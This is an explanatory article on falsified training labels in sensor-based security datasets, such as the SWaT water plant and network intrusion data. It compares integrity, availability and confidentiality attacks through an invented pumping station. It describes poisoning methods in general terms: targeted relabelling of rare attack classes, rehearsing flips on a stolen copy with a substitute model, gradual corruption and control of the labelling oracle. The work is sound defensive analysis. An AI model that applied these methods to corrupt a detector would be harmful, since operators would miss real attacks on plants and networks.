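# Falsified Training Labels in Sensor-Based Security Datasets: Integrity Attacks Compared with Confidentiality and Availability Attacks

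## How sensor-based security datasets get their labels

Falsified training labels are labels that an attacker has made false in a machine-learning system's training data. In security, that system is usually a detector, a program that uses sensor measurements to decide whether an attack is under way. Its builders collect past records, label each one (for example, "attack" or "normal"), and train the program to tell them apart. An attacker who gets certain break-ins labelled "normal" may cause the detector to ignore break-ins of that kind. Security engineers class this as an attack on integrity, rather than on confidentiality (exposing data to people with no right to it) or availability (putting a system out of use). Careless labelling also produces false labels, as Abrishami points out in *An Effective Approach to Detect Label Noise* (2022).

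How hard it is to plant a false label depends largely on where the labels come from.

### From a reading to a detector

A physical sensor converts a physical quantity into an electronic value. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) uses the word this way for the flow meters, tank-level gauges and pH analysers of SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). The dataset also records the plant's actuators, which are pumps and valves that turn a signal into a physical action. Network engineers also use "sensor" for equipment with no physical probe. In STIG Viewer's *SRG NET 000110 IDPS 000070* (2012), a security requirement for intrusion-detection products, "sensor" typically means equipment that monitors a wired or wireless network, and "agent" means monitoring software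 on a single computer. This section covers both kinds of sensor because both produce long streams of time-stamped measurements that somebody has to label.

*Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012) shows how sensor readings become labelled data, although it covers activities such as walking and sitting rather than attacks. Thirty volunteers wore a phone at the waist while its motion sensors took 50 readings a second. A single reading contains very little information, so the researchers cut the stream into windows of 2.56 seconds, or 128 readings, each overlapping the next by half. From each window they calculated 561 features, the values a program uses to predict the label. They also filmed the volunteers and used the video to label the data by hand with one of six activities, which produced 10,299 labelled windows. They used data from 70% of the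 volunteers for training and held back the rest for testing.

Security datasets go through much the same steps. For *DataSense* (2025), researchers at the University of New Brunswick carried out 50 kinds of attack on an industrial test network while recording sensor readings and network traffic together. According to its documentation, they then cut the recordings into windows of one to ten seconds and calculated features for each device.

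Supervised learning is learning from labelled examples. The program starts with a poor rule for predicting the label from the features, compares its predictions with the given labels, and adjusts the rule to reduce the disagreement. The labels are its only standard of correctness, so if an attack window is labelled "normal", the program is trained to classify it as normal. Once deployed, the detector calculates the same features from live readings and predicts the label itself.

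A detector produces a false positive when it raises an alarm about something harmless, and a false negative when it passes an attack as normal. Recall is the share of real attacks that it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. The two can differ widely. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, report 87% precision and 41% recall for a model that sorts security incidents for Microsoft's customers, so its verdicts were usually right but it missed more than half of what it should have picked out. Builders calculate these scores by comparing the detector's output with the labels of the test data, so false labels there also distort the scores.

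Because networks and attacks change, builders usually retrain, replacing the old detector with one trained on newer records. Microsoft's system does this every week. Before storing a new model, the engineers check that its overall quality is within a few percentage points of the previous model's. A model can pass this check even if a modest number of its training labels are false.

### What a security dataset contains

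Cyber-physical systems are plants, vehicles and other machinery under computer control. Tantawy (2022), in *On the Elements of Datasets for Cyber Physical Systems Security*, recommends that datasets for these systems include sensor readings, commands sent to actuators, outside disturbances, likely equipment failures, network traffic, logs from the individual computers, and labels covering each attack from its first steps. None of the available datasets Tantawy surveyed contained the computer logs.

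Physical readings and network traffic may not show what caused an event, which limits what a label can mean. Tantawy describes a controller that somebody switches to manual mode before ordering a motor to run faster. The command might come from an operator, an intruder at the operator's workstation, or another machine on the network impersonating that workstation. The motor's behavior and the network traffic are the same in all three cases, apart from early traces of the impersonation that fade with time. Only the workstation's own log distinguishes them. A broken part and a cyberattack can also have the same effect on physical readings. Tantawy would therefore give every record two labels, one identifying the attack it belongs to and one recording whether the plant is healthy or faulty, whereas most datasets use only "attack" or "normal".

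### Who or what supplies the label

The *labelling oracle* is the source of the labels that training treats as true. It can be a person, a script, a combination of antivirus products or another model. Computer scientists use "oracle" for a source whose answers a procedure accepts without checking, whether or not they are correct.

Labels for data from a test plant usually come from a schedule of attacks. Goh and colleagues ran the SWaT test plant undisturbed for seven days, then attacked it 36 times over four days. They logged when each attack began and ended, which sensor or pump it touched and what it was meant to achieve. Afterwards they used the logged start and end times to label the readings, one for every second, by hand. Such labels can be falsified by whoever keeps the log, or by anyone who can edit it or put the recording clock out of step with it.

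In SWaT, a single log entry accounts for about two-thirds of the attack labels. The dataset's four days of attacks fill 449,920 seconds of data, and *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports that 12.14% of it is anomalous, or roughly 54,600 seconds. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that the longest attack lasted 598 minutes, or nearly 35,900 seconds.

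Network researchers use schedules too, but *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021), a review of how people label network traffic, also describes labelling traffic by its source or destination. In the DARPA datasets of 1998 and 1999, traffic from outside a simulated air force base was labelled malicious and traffic from inside was labelled normal. Other groups set up honeypots, decoy machines that no legitimate user has reason to contact, and label everything that reaches the monitored services as malicious. This captures real attacks instead of staged ones, but it also lets anyone add ordinary-looking traffic to the attack class by sending it to the decoy.

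When sensors measure people, the labels usually come from someone watching video of them. *DOO-RE* (2024), a dataset from sensors in a meeting room, had one annotator watch the video of each episode and choose an activity. Other annotators then checked random parts of the same video, and the label was kept if they agreed. This check makes it harder for a single dishonest annotator to falsify labels. It would be much easier for someone who could alter the video, or shift its clock relative to the sensors' clock, because the honest annotators would then agree on the wrong label.

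Some datasets come from contributors who label their own readings. Guerra and colleagues describe IoT Inspector, an open-source program that people run at home to capture and label the traffic of their smart devices. The labels identify the type of device rather than attacks, though a detector could use them to learn how a camera normally behaves. This approach is vulnerable because anyone can contribute by installing the program, and each contributor controls both the readings and the labels.

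Monitoring agents can collect thousands of program files from office computers, and dataset builders often label these files by antivirus consensus. They submit each file to many antivirus products and label it malware if enough of them flag it. An outsider can cause a false label by building a harmless file that several products flag, or malware that most of them miss.

User reports are another source of labels. OCEANS, a web application that Guerra and colleagues discuss, lets security staff submit suspicious events and lets others agree or disagree. Its suspicion score for an internet address is the number of events involving that address, plus the agreements and minus the disagreements, so a few colluding accounts could raise or lower it. On a much larger scale, Microsoft's public GUIDE dataset holds about a million incidents that customers' own security analysts graded as true positives,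 false positives or benign. When grades for an incident conflict, Freitas and Gharib use the majority grade and resolve ties in favour of "true positive". Falsifying a grade requires a dishonest or deceived analyst, or an intruder using an analyst's account.

Devices can also label data automatically, based on what happens after a measurement. A radio might listen to a channel, transmit, and then record the channel as free or busy depending on whether an acknowledgement comes back. An attacker with a jammer across the street can block the acknowledgement, making the radio record a free channel as busy.

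Last, the oracle may be another model or detector. Kim, Sim and Choi (2018), in *Generating Labeled Flow Data from MAWILab Traces for Network Intrusion Detection*, inferred labels for recorded internet traffic from the logs of an intrusion-detection system, so any traffic that system misclassifies gets a false label in the new dataset. Hota, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Virtual Annotators for Time-series Physical Sensing Data*, tried the language model GPT-4 as the labeller. Given raw motion readings and a few labelled examples, it could not reliably tell running from walking. It did better when a second program first condensed the readings into a form that separated the activities. Newer models may well do better still, but an attacker could target the model, the program that condenses the readings, or the examples in the prompt.

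### Why a doubtful label is hard to check

The label "attack" on a pressure trace can't be checked by looking at the trace, the way the label "cat" can be checked by looking at the photograph. A dip in pressure could come from a burst pipe, a maintenance crew closing a valve, or an intruder closing the same valve. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as a log, video footage, or the memory of whoever was on shift.

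Often nobody outside the original team can get the evidence behind a dataset's labels. For *The SPHERE Challenge* (2016), a smart-home dataset, 12 trained annotators worked from head-mounted camera video that the dataset's makers did not release. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) added 9,980 new labels to GUIDE, marking the incidents that analysts should look at first. The experts who chose them saw the full security context, while the public gets scrubbed identifiers and rankings. There are decent privacy reasons for both decisions, but they leave outsiders with little evidence for checking a label they suspect is wrong. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found apparent mislabelling in every benchmark it examined, but conceded that the datasets' creators might have relied on information that readers lack.

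Delays also make labels less reliable. *Handling Missing Annotations in Supervised Learning Data* (2020) explains that annotators of non-visual home sensors usually work some time after the event and struggle to give each reading a definite label. In an industrial plant, the effects of an attack can also outlast it. In one SWaT attack, Goh and colleagues shut off a pump and held a tank's level reading at 700 mm from 6:30 to 6:42 p.m., and the readings took nearly two hours to settle. Labels that follow the log mark those twelve minutes as an attack and the disturbed readings afterwards as normal, so an alarm at 7:00 would be counted as a false positive. Readings can also be labeled as an attack before the plant is affected, because SWaT's makers applied the label from the launch of an attack rather than from when the plant began to change. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and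 Datasets for Security Research* (2021) flags this choice as a possible source of error. The readings alone therefore may not show whether a label is false or faithful to the log.

Even basic facts about the attacks can be hard to establish. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks on SWaT, none longer than about an hour, while SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41 for the same four days. The 598-minute attack does not fit the original description. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page, which covers a sister plant that distributes water, announced a label file and an attack table with corrected dates in December 2019. Both are test plants, where the people who labelled the data had also carried out the attacks. Goh and colleagues remark that at a real plant, faults or attacks "can only be assumed at best".

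### An invented pumping station

A hypothetical pumping station has sensors for pressure, flow and valve position. Its operators hold 10,000 labelled windows of readings, of which 9,500 are normal and 500 are attacks. Of the attack windows, 50 show one particular kind of valve manipulation and 450 show other kinds of attack.

Attacks make up 5% of the station's windows, which is at least plausible. In the same 2026 figures that have SWaT at 12.1%, attacks make up 5.8% of the test data for the water-distribution plant and 4.0% for HAI, a dataset from a power-generation testbed. Harmless records normally outnumber attacks, though *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) notes that several researchers alter the proportions to even them out.

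When normal windows outnumber attack windows this heavily, accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. A detector that labeled every window normal would have 95% accuracy and zero recall. One that misclassified only the 50 valve-manipulation windows would have 99.5% accuracy and 90% recall, but it would miss every instance of valve manipulation.

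## Integrity, availability and confidentiality attacks on the same dataset

An intruder who gains access to the pumping station's 10,000 labelled windows could copy them, make them unusable or change a few of them. Security engineers would call these attacks on confidentiality, availability and integrity, respectively. Machine learning researchers don't all use these terms in the same way, so "availability attack" in one paper and "integrity attack" in another may describe the same false labels.

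### What the words mean for stored data

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the data, and availability means that authorised people can get the data promptly and reliably. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives similar definitions. It also counts unauthorised insertions and deletions as integrity attacks, so adding 50 invented windows to the station's dataset would be as much a breach as relabelling 50 real ones.

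A single attack can damage more than one property. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can use them. Cawthra and colleagues class it as an attack on data integrity, presumably because it alters the files, but the victim notices the loss of availability because work stops.

Security standards also differ on whether data must be true to have integrity. The *integrity* entry in NIST's online glossary collects more than twenty definitions. Most concern unauthorised change or destruction, and a few include accuracy or correctness. The *Data Integrity* entry in IADC's drilling-industry lexicon reproduces a definition from an industrial-control standard, with a note that integrity concerns whether values stay constant, not what they represent or how trustworthy their source is. Under that definition, a false label has integrity as long as nobody has changed it since it was entered.

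Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues (1991), in *Integrity in Automated Information Systems*, a report for the US National Computer Security Center, concluded that the field could do without a single definition of integrity. They expected data to match what the data represent in the outside world. They also distinguished between preventing changes by unauthorised users and preventing improper changes by authorised users. This distinction matters for labels because a bribed annotator at the pumping station is authorised to enter them, and so breaks no access rule by recording a break-in as "normal".

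*Dataset integrity* is best defined narrowly, as the absence of unauthorised changes to the stored data. An intruder who flips a stored label breaches it, whether or not the change affects the detector. A label that was already false when an authorised person or script recorded it breaches integrity only in the wider sense that Mayfield and colleagues had in mind. Every falsified label is a breach in that wider sense, but software that detects file changes will catch only those altered after they were recorded.

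### What the words mean for a detector

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, sort attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve:

- An *availability breakdown* disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system's services.
- An *integrity violation* makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce the predictions the attacker wants.
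- A *privacy compromise* leaks restricted information about the system, such as its training data or the numerical weights inside the model.

Some machine-learning security taxonomies use "privacy" where traditional security taxonomies use "confidentiality", because machine-learning researchers already used "privacy" for both the theft of a model's details and the exposure of its training data.

Their privacy category covers what an attacker can learn from a model already in use, such as whether a certain record was in the training data. Copying the pumping station's files off a server is the plainest confidentiality breach, but it is ordinary computer crime, which they leave to ordinary security taxonomies. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, similarly treats access to stored training data as a traditional access-control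 problem. That exclusion is reasonable for a taxonomy, but the station's operators have to consider both stolen files and leaks through the model.

The term "availability" fits detectors awkwardly, because a detector that is wrong 30% of the time still gives an answer for every window, so nobody has lost access to it in the usual sense. Papernot and colleagues consider availability ill-defined for a model on its own and apply it to the whole system around the model. Operators who can't rely on the alarms have, in effect, lost the alarm system. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, concede in a footnote to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that the usage is peculiar. They note that the common "availability" attacks come from large-scale damage to the integrity of a system's output, but that researchers have widely adopted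 the name. Vassilev and colleagues include one attack closer to the classical meaning, which slows a model down by forcing it to do extra computation.

"Integrity" has two meanings here, one about stored records and one about a detector's output, and either can fail without the other. If an intruder relabels two of the station's 50 valve-manipulation windows as normal, the dataset's integrity is breached, but the retrained detector may still catch valve manipulation because the other 48 windows outweigh them. An attacker can also leave the dataset alone and disguise a live attack so that a properly trained detector passes it. Vassilev and colleagues count this technique, called *evasion*, as an integrity violation even though every stored record is intact. A falsified label contributes to an integrity violation in this second sense only if the detector then makes the errors the attacker wanted.

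Vassilev and colleagues discuss label flipping (changing labels while leaving the features alone) under both availability attacks and targeted poisoning. The act of changing a label is the same in both. As an availability attack, label flipping is a simple way to reduce a model's overall performance, though it may require corrupting a large share of the examples. As targeted poisoning, it is an effective way for an attacker who controls the labels to change the predictions on a few chosen examples.

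### Where the taxonomies disagree

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sets out a taxonomy that much later work on detectors adopted. It describes a filter that stands between attackers and the assets it protects. The filter's integrity goal is to keep attackers away from those assets, so a missed attack violates integrity. Its availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation, so blocking something harmless usually violates availability. The taxonomy separately distinguishes attacks *targeted* at a particular input from *indiscriminate* ones, so an attacker can mount a targeted availability attack or an indiscriminate integrity attack.

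A year later, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), a group including three of the same researchers, redefined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes effectively unusable. Their paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (which predates NIST's work of the same title), also added privacy violations. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) kept that definition in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. But *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), a study of malware detection on Android phones, returned to the older one, in which misclassifying harmless programs as malware is enough.

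Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) classify all data poisoning under integrity in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard. They include indiscriminate poisoning, which is meant to put a system out of action. Their reasoning is a little hard to follow, because they define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, yet they also say that poisoning involves no violation of access in the traditional sense, since the attacker may be an ordinary user whose input the system learns from.

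These schemes classify a targeted false alarm differently. An attacker might relabel the windows from one maintenance crew's routine pipe-flushing as attacks, so that the detector raises an alarm every time the crew flushes the pipes. For Barreno and colleagues, this is an availability attack. They describe a very similar case, the rogue filter, in which an attacker trains a spam filter to block a certain legitimate message. For Vassilev and colleagues, it is targeted poisoning and therefore an integrity violation, because the attacker has changed the predictions on a few chosen examples. Huang and colleagues' definition of an availability attack does not really fit, since a few false alarms about pipe-flushing hardly make the detector unusable. However, they call their own attack on a single chosen email an availability attack.

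Papernot and colleagues would agree with NIST, since they define integrity attacks as those that produce outputs the attacker chooses. Their example, false positives in a face-recognition system, does little to distinguish their definition from that of Barreno and colleagues, who would presumably also call it an integrity violation when a false match at a door lets a stranger in.

The schemes agree more closely on label flips that hide a whole class of attacks. If the attacker relabels every valve-manipulation window as normal and the detector then misses valve manipulation, both schemes would call it an integrity violation, Barreno and colleagues because attacks get through and Vassilev and colleagues because the attacker wanted that prediction. Vassilev and colleagues discuss poisoning of whole subgroups of examples under targeted poisoning.

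Their sorting is not entirely consistent, however. Under availability they list an attack on detectors for industrial control systems, in which the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector retrains, so that real attacks later go undetected. That looks like an integrity violation by their definition of an attacker's objectives. Perhaps they reasoned that a detector missing real attacks is as useless as one that is switched off. This reasoning has some merit if the hidden class is large. Relabelling all 500 of the station's attack windows as normal would give the attacker what they want, a detector that never raises an alarm, and that detector would also be useless to the operators.

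| Scheme | Chosen harmless event raises an alarm | One kind of attack goes undetected | Errors across the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Availability | Integrity | Integrity for missed attacks, availability for false alarms |
| Huang and colleagues | Unclear from the definition; availability in their email example | Integrity | Availability |
| Papernot and colleagues | Integrity | Integrity | Availability, for the system as a whole |
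| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity | Integrity, with the industrial-control attack as an exception | Availability |

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey that inspired NIST's classes of poisoning, avoids some of this trouble by recording separately whether an attack is meant to affect particular examples and whether it is meant to cause a particular kind of error. When comparing two experiments, it is safer to check both points before relying on either paper's use of "integrity".

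Attacks that falsify labels seem better classified by the attacker's objective. An attacker causes a chosen false alarm or a chosen missed attack in the same way, by getting selected examples mislabeled and waiting for the detector to retrain. Classifying the two under different security properties because they produce opposite errors hides this similarity.

### Three attacks on the pumping station

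Suppose the station's detector makes no mistakes when trained on the true labels, so any errors come from the attack. Its operators test each new version on another 10,000 windows with true labels and the same make-up as the training data.

An attacker who copies the station's training data breaches its confidentiality but changes no labels, so the retrained detector and its scores stay the same. Copying does not affect the data's integrity or availability, at least for now.

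If an attacker picks 3,000 windows at random and reverses their labels, about 2,850 normal windows become "attack" and about 150 attack windows become "normal". About 3,200 windows are then labelled "attack", of which only about 350 are real attacks. The detector's error rate won't necessarily be 30%, because it depends on how the detector learns. Roughly 70% of the windows in any group of similar ones still have the right label, so a program that averages over similar examples may recover much of the correct rule, while one that memorises its training data will reproduce the false labels. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which random flips degraded a classifier only once they reached about 40% of the labels.

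Suppose the detector misclassifies 30% of the windows in each class, so its test accuracy is 70%. It catches 350 of the 500 attacks but raises 2,850 false alarms, about eight for every correct alarm, which no operator would tolerate for long.

If the attacker relabels the 50 valve-manipulation windows as normal, the result may be the detector described earlier, which misses every valve attack but still has 99.5% accuracy, 90% recall and, because it raises no false alarms, 100% precision. This attack needs one-sixtieth as many false labels as the random attack. It lowers the share of training windows labelled "attack" from 5% to 4.5%, while random relabelling raises it to 32%. A quality check like Microsoft's, which allows for a small drop in performance, would stop the detector trained on randomly relabelled data. It could easily pass the one that misses valve attacks if the engineers look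 at accuracy rather than recall.

The operators can see even the 10% shortfall in recall only because the test labels are correct. If the attacker falsified the valve labels before the operators split their records into training and test data, the test windows of valve manipulation would also be labelled "normal". The detector's output would match every label, and the operators would measure 100% accuracy and 100% recall.

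| | Copying the data | Relabelling 3,000 windows at random | Relabelling the 50 valve windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | None | 3,000 | 50 |
| Accuracy on a truthful test | Unchanged | 70% | 99.5% |
| Recall on a truthful test | Unchanged | 70% | 90% |
| Access needed | Permission to read | Ability to change labels in bulk | Ability to change or influence a few labels, and a way to pick them out |
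| Visible symptom | None in the detector; perhaps an odd entry in an access log | Constant false alarms and poor scores | Missed valve attacks, which may look like equipment faults |
| Likely time to discovery | Anywhere from the next log review to never | The next test, or the first shift | Possibly not until a valve attack does damage |
| Remedy | Close the way in; the copy stays out | Restore the labels from a backup and retrain | Find and correct the false labels, retrain, and look back for attacks that got through |
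| Useful controls | Encryption, limits on who can read, access logs | Limits on who can write, backups, tests before deployment | Separate recall for each kind of attack, records of who labelled what, independent checks of rare classes |

The access row needs qualification because an attacker may be able to influence labels without permission to edit them. Siva Kumar and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, so any user there could corrupt it by talking to it. A security detector that learns from outsiders' submissions is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

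The times to discovery are judgements rather than measurements, but published advice is consistent with them. Vassilev and colleagues write that standard performance scores usually reveal availability poisoning, because the scores fall so far, and that targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. Barreno and colleagues had earlier argued that users who notice a security system failing may lose confidence and abandon it, but that the risks can be greater if they don't notice.

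An attacker can also go undetected for longer by corrupting the data gradually. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic across a large network to spot floods of junk traffic. The attacker added extra traffic along the route they planned to flood later, so that the detector came to accept large swings there as normal. The extra traffic grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week, depending on the version of the attack. The faster schedules made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice. That detector trained without labels, so the attack altered only the measurements, but an attacker could falsify labels just as gradually by flipping a few before each retraining.

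How easy the labels are to repair depends on when they became false. If an intruder changed them in storage, comparing the file with an older backup will list every changed label in seconds, whether there are 50 or 3,000. Cawthra and colleagues recommend controls suited to this kind of attack, including backups, logging and software that monitors files for changes. If the labels were false when first entered, every backup contains the same false labels, so the comparison shows no difference.

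For that problem, Berghoff and colleagues recommend that developers analyse any automated labelling routines, consider how reliable the human labellers are, and check random samples of labels from a program or an outside supplier. Random sampling works much better against indiscriminate attacks than against targeted ones. After the random relabelling, a checker who could always recognise a false label would find about 30 in 100 windows drawn at random. After the valve relabelling, 100 windows drawn from those labelled "normal" would more likely than not contain no false labels. Sampling by type of event would do better, provided the station has a record, separate from the altered labels, of which windows involve valves.

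The two relabelling attacks are also less distinct in practice than in the table. Huang and colleagues suggest that a spammer might make a filter block legitimate email so that its owner turns it off and starts seeing spam again. Pumping station operators who have dealt with eight false alarms for every real one may likewise start ignoring the alarms, and then valve attacks get through along with all the others. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could therefore use an availability attack to get the result of an integrity attack, at least until someone restores the labels.

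### How a stolen copy can prepare an integrity attack

Copying the station's dataset damages nothing by itself, but it can help an attacker decide which labels to falsify. The attacker can see from the copy that only 50 windows involve valve manipulation and where they are, and so knows how few labels need changing. The attacker can also use the copy to privately train a *substitute model*, a detector that stands in for the real one. Papernot and colleagues describe attackers using such a model to test inputs before sending them to the victim's system.

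To plant false labels, the attacker would flip some labels in the copy, retrain the substitute, and check whether it now classifies valve manipulation as normal and how much its overall scores have dropped. The attacker would flip a few more labels if the substitute still caught too many valve attacks, or try a smaller or different set if the scores dropped enough to look suspicious. Papernot and colleagues note that searching for the most harmful labels this way takes a lot of computation, because each candidate change requires training a new model. With a stolen copy, the attacker can make all the failed attempts on their own computer, so only the final set of changes reaches the station.

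An attacker may not need a full copy of the dataset. Barreno and colleagues consider an attacker who eavesdrops on all the network traffic from which the defender is collecting training data. At the pumping station, this could reveal the sensor readings but probably not the labels. Biggio and colleagues describe a way to make up for the missing labels, in which the attacker submits examples to the working detector, records how it classifies them, and trains a substitute detector on those classifications.

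An attacker can falsify labels without first stealing the dataset. Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoning a whole subgroup of examples requires very little knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned examples proportional to the subgroup's size. A dishonest annotator who already knows what valve manipulation looks like could label it "normal" whenever it appears. Rehearsing the attack on stolen data can also mislead the attacker, because the station may have retrained on newer records since the theft or may use a learning method that is affected differently by the same flipped labels.

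Biggio and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy for these reasons, and say that analysts often assume an attacker knows at least the learning method and the features. Keeping the dataset confidential is still worthwhile because it makes careful targeting harder. If the operators find that someone has copied it, they should immediately save a dated copy of the labels and compare later versions with it, checking the rare classes most closely.

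Poisoning can also help an attacker breach confidentiality. Biggio and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a detector for malicious PDF files. The attacker adds malicious PDFs with features identifying a particular author to the training data, then submits other PDFs with those features and checks whether the detector flags them. The results may leak private information about the people who wrote other files in the training set.

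## What an attacker gains by controlling the labelling oracle

An attacker who knows which labels to falsify still needs a way to falsify them. At the pumping station, a label might start as an analyst's judgement, go into a log, and end up in the stored file used to train the detector. The attacker's options depend on which of these steps they can reach.

### Four levels of control over labels

The weakest attacker is a *submitter*, who can send records to the dataset but cannot set their labels. Anyone who sends traffic to a honeypot or uploads a file to an antivirus service is in this position. Submitters can look for records that an honest oracle will mislabel, an attack called label spoofing.

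An *editor* can change some labels after the oracle has recorded them. An intruder with write access to the station's label file could mark all 50 valve-manipulation windows "normal" without knowing how the analysts work. But editors can only change existing records, and every change makes the file differ from older copies.

A *co-labeller* is one of several people or programs whose verdicts the dataset's builders combine. Suppose three analysts label every window at the station, the majority decides, and one of the three is dishonest. To get a valve attack recorded as "normal", the dishonest analyst needs at least one of the other two to miss it. If each honest analyst independently misses 5% of valve attacks, the majority will mislabel 9.75% of them, or about five of the 50 valve-attack windows. With three honest analysts, the majority would mislabel only about 0.7%. If the three analysts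 divided up the windows instead, the dishonest one could mislabel about 17 of the 50 without needing anyone else to miss them.

An attacker's gain also depends on how ties are broken. Ties between Microsoft's incident grades count as "true positive", so if two analysts grade an incident and one is dishonest, that analyst can get a harmless incident recorded as an attack but can't hide a real attack that the other has recognised.

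Last, a *controller* decides which labels the oracle gives. The controller could be the station's only annotator, the programmer of a labelling script, or an intruder in the detection system whose logs supply the labels. A controller doesn't need to alter the stored file, and can keep falsifying labels as long as the station uses the oracle.

| | Labels the attacker can falsify | Does an older copy of the file reveal it? | Do later records get false labels too? |
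|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Those the honest oracle gets wrong | No | Only if the attacker keeps submitting |
| Editor | Any stored label within reach | Yes, if the copy predates the change | Only if the attacker comes back |
| Co-labeller | Those where enough other labellers err, or nobody else votes | No | Yes, within the same limits |
| Controller | Any label the oracle gives | No | Yes |

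This ranking isn't strict, since an editor with access to the whole file could do far more damage than a co-labeller whom the others outvote. The categories can also overlap. An intruder who altered SWaT's attack log before the researchers turned it into labels would have edited a file, but the effect would be the same as controlling the labelling oracle.

Vassilev and colleagues divide this range using the *label limit*, a restriction that they list among attacker capabilities. It applies to attackers who don't control the labels of the examples they poison, as in clean-label poisoning, while ordinary poisoning attacks assume that they do. The label limit therefore applies to submitters but not to editors or controllers. A co-labeller doesn't fit neatly into either group.

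Label flipping works so well as a targeted attack once the attacker controls the labelling function, they write, that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting, where the attacker cannot choose the labels. Researchers have thus studied the most powerful attacker less because the attack is too easy to be an interesting research problem, so the smaller amount of research is weak evidence of how often real attackers get that kind of control. Clean-label backdoors also typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors whose makers can choose the labels.

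### What an honest oracle prevents

An attacker who can only submit records to an honest oracle g can add only pairs of the form (x, g(x)) to the dataset, where g(x) is the label g gives to record x. An attacker who also controls the oracle can add any pair (x, y). An attacker who controls the oracle but can't submit records has to wait for suitable ones to arrive, but can then give them any label they choose.

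Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out how much protection the honest oracle gives to one simple kind of detector. The detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. It learns from one record at a time. Their attacker knows all the clean data and the learning method, and can insert extra records anywhere in the stream. The attack succeeds if the finished detector's weights come close enough to the attacker's target weights.

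Each record changes the weights as follows:

θ(new) = θ(old) + s · y · x

Here θ is the list of weights and x is the list of features. The label y is +1 for "attack" and −1 for "normal", and s is a positive number that shrinks as the detector's prediction matches the label more confidently. A record labelled "attack" moves the weights towards its features, and a record labelled "normal" moves them away.

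An attacker who can choose both the features x and the label y can push the weights in any direction. Wang and colleagues prove that a simple attack then gets within a distance ε of the target weights after inserting more than C log(λ/ε) records, where λ is the magnitude of the target weight vector and C is a constant that depends on how large the features may be. Halving ε therefore adds only a fixed number of records.

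An honest oracle limits the weights an attacker can give the detector. Suppose a pumping station's detector uses two features, a pressure score and a valve score, where zero is typical and higher is more suspicious. An honest analyst labels a window "attack" if its scores add up to more than zero. The two entries of y · x then never add up to less than zero, because a window with a negative total gets the label −1, which reverses both signs. If the detector starts with weights of zero, their total can never become negative, no matter how many windows the attacker submits. The attacker therefore cannot produce weights of (−1, −1), which would reverse every verdict.

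The attacker can still do serious damage when every training label is correct. Suppose clean records have brought the weights to (1, 1), and the attacker wants (10, −5). The required change is (9, −6). Its components add up to 3, so the honest analyst will label windows with scores in that proportion "attack", and each one will push the weights toward the target. These windows combine a large pressure disturbance with an unusually quiet valve, so the detector learns to treat valve activity as a sign of normal operation. A valve attack with scores of (0.2, 0.8) will then get a total of 10 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.8 = −2 and pass as normal, although the analyst would have called it an attack.

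Wang and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If honest labelling leaves open a direct path from the current weights to the target, the number of records the simple attack needs again grows only logarithmically. If all the permitted values of y · x lie in a convex region that does not intersect the target's direction, the attack cannot succeed with any number of records. Between these two cases, the attack can be anything from fast to impossible. They tested several other defences on real datasets, but they had no suitable labelling functions for testing this one. The evidence for it is therefore a proof about one simple type of model.

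An attacker who can choose any label may still fail if correct records keep arriving. Wang and colleagues give two artificial examples in which the attacker can add one record, with any label, for every ten clean ones. With a single feature that has two possible values, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean records, because each clean record contains everything the detector needs to recover. With 10,000 features and records that are each informative about only one, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean records.

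In both examples, the clean records have correct labels. An attacker who controls the oracle could falsify those labels too, and then the detector would never get the correctly labelled records it needs in order to recover.

### Does the attacker need the oracle to make mistakes?

Researchers have disagreed about what an attacker gains by controlling the oracle in *active learning*, where the detector selects records for the oracle to label, usually the ones it is least certain about. This saves analysts a lot of work, but it also lets an attacker influence the selection by submitting confusing records. Brad Miller, Alex Kantchelian and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014).

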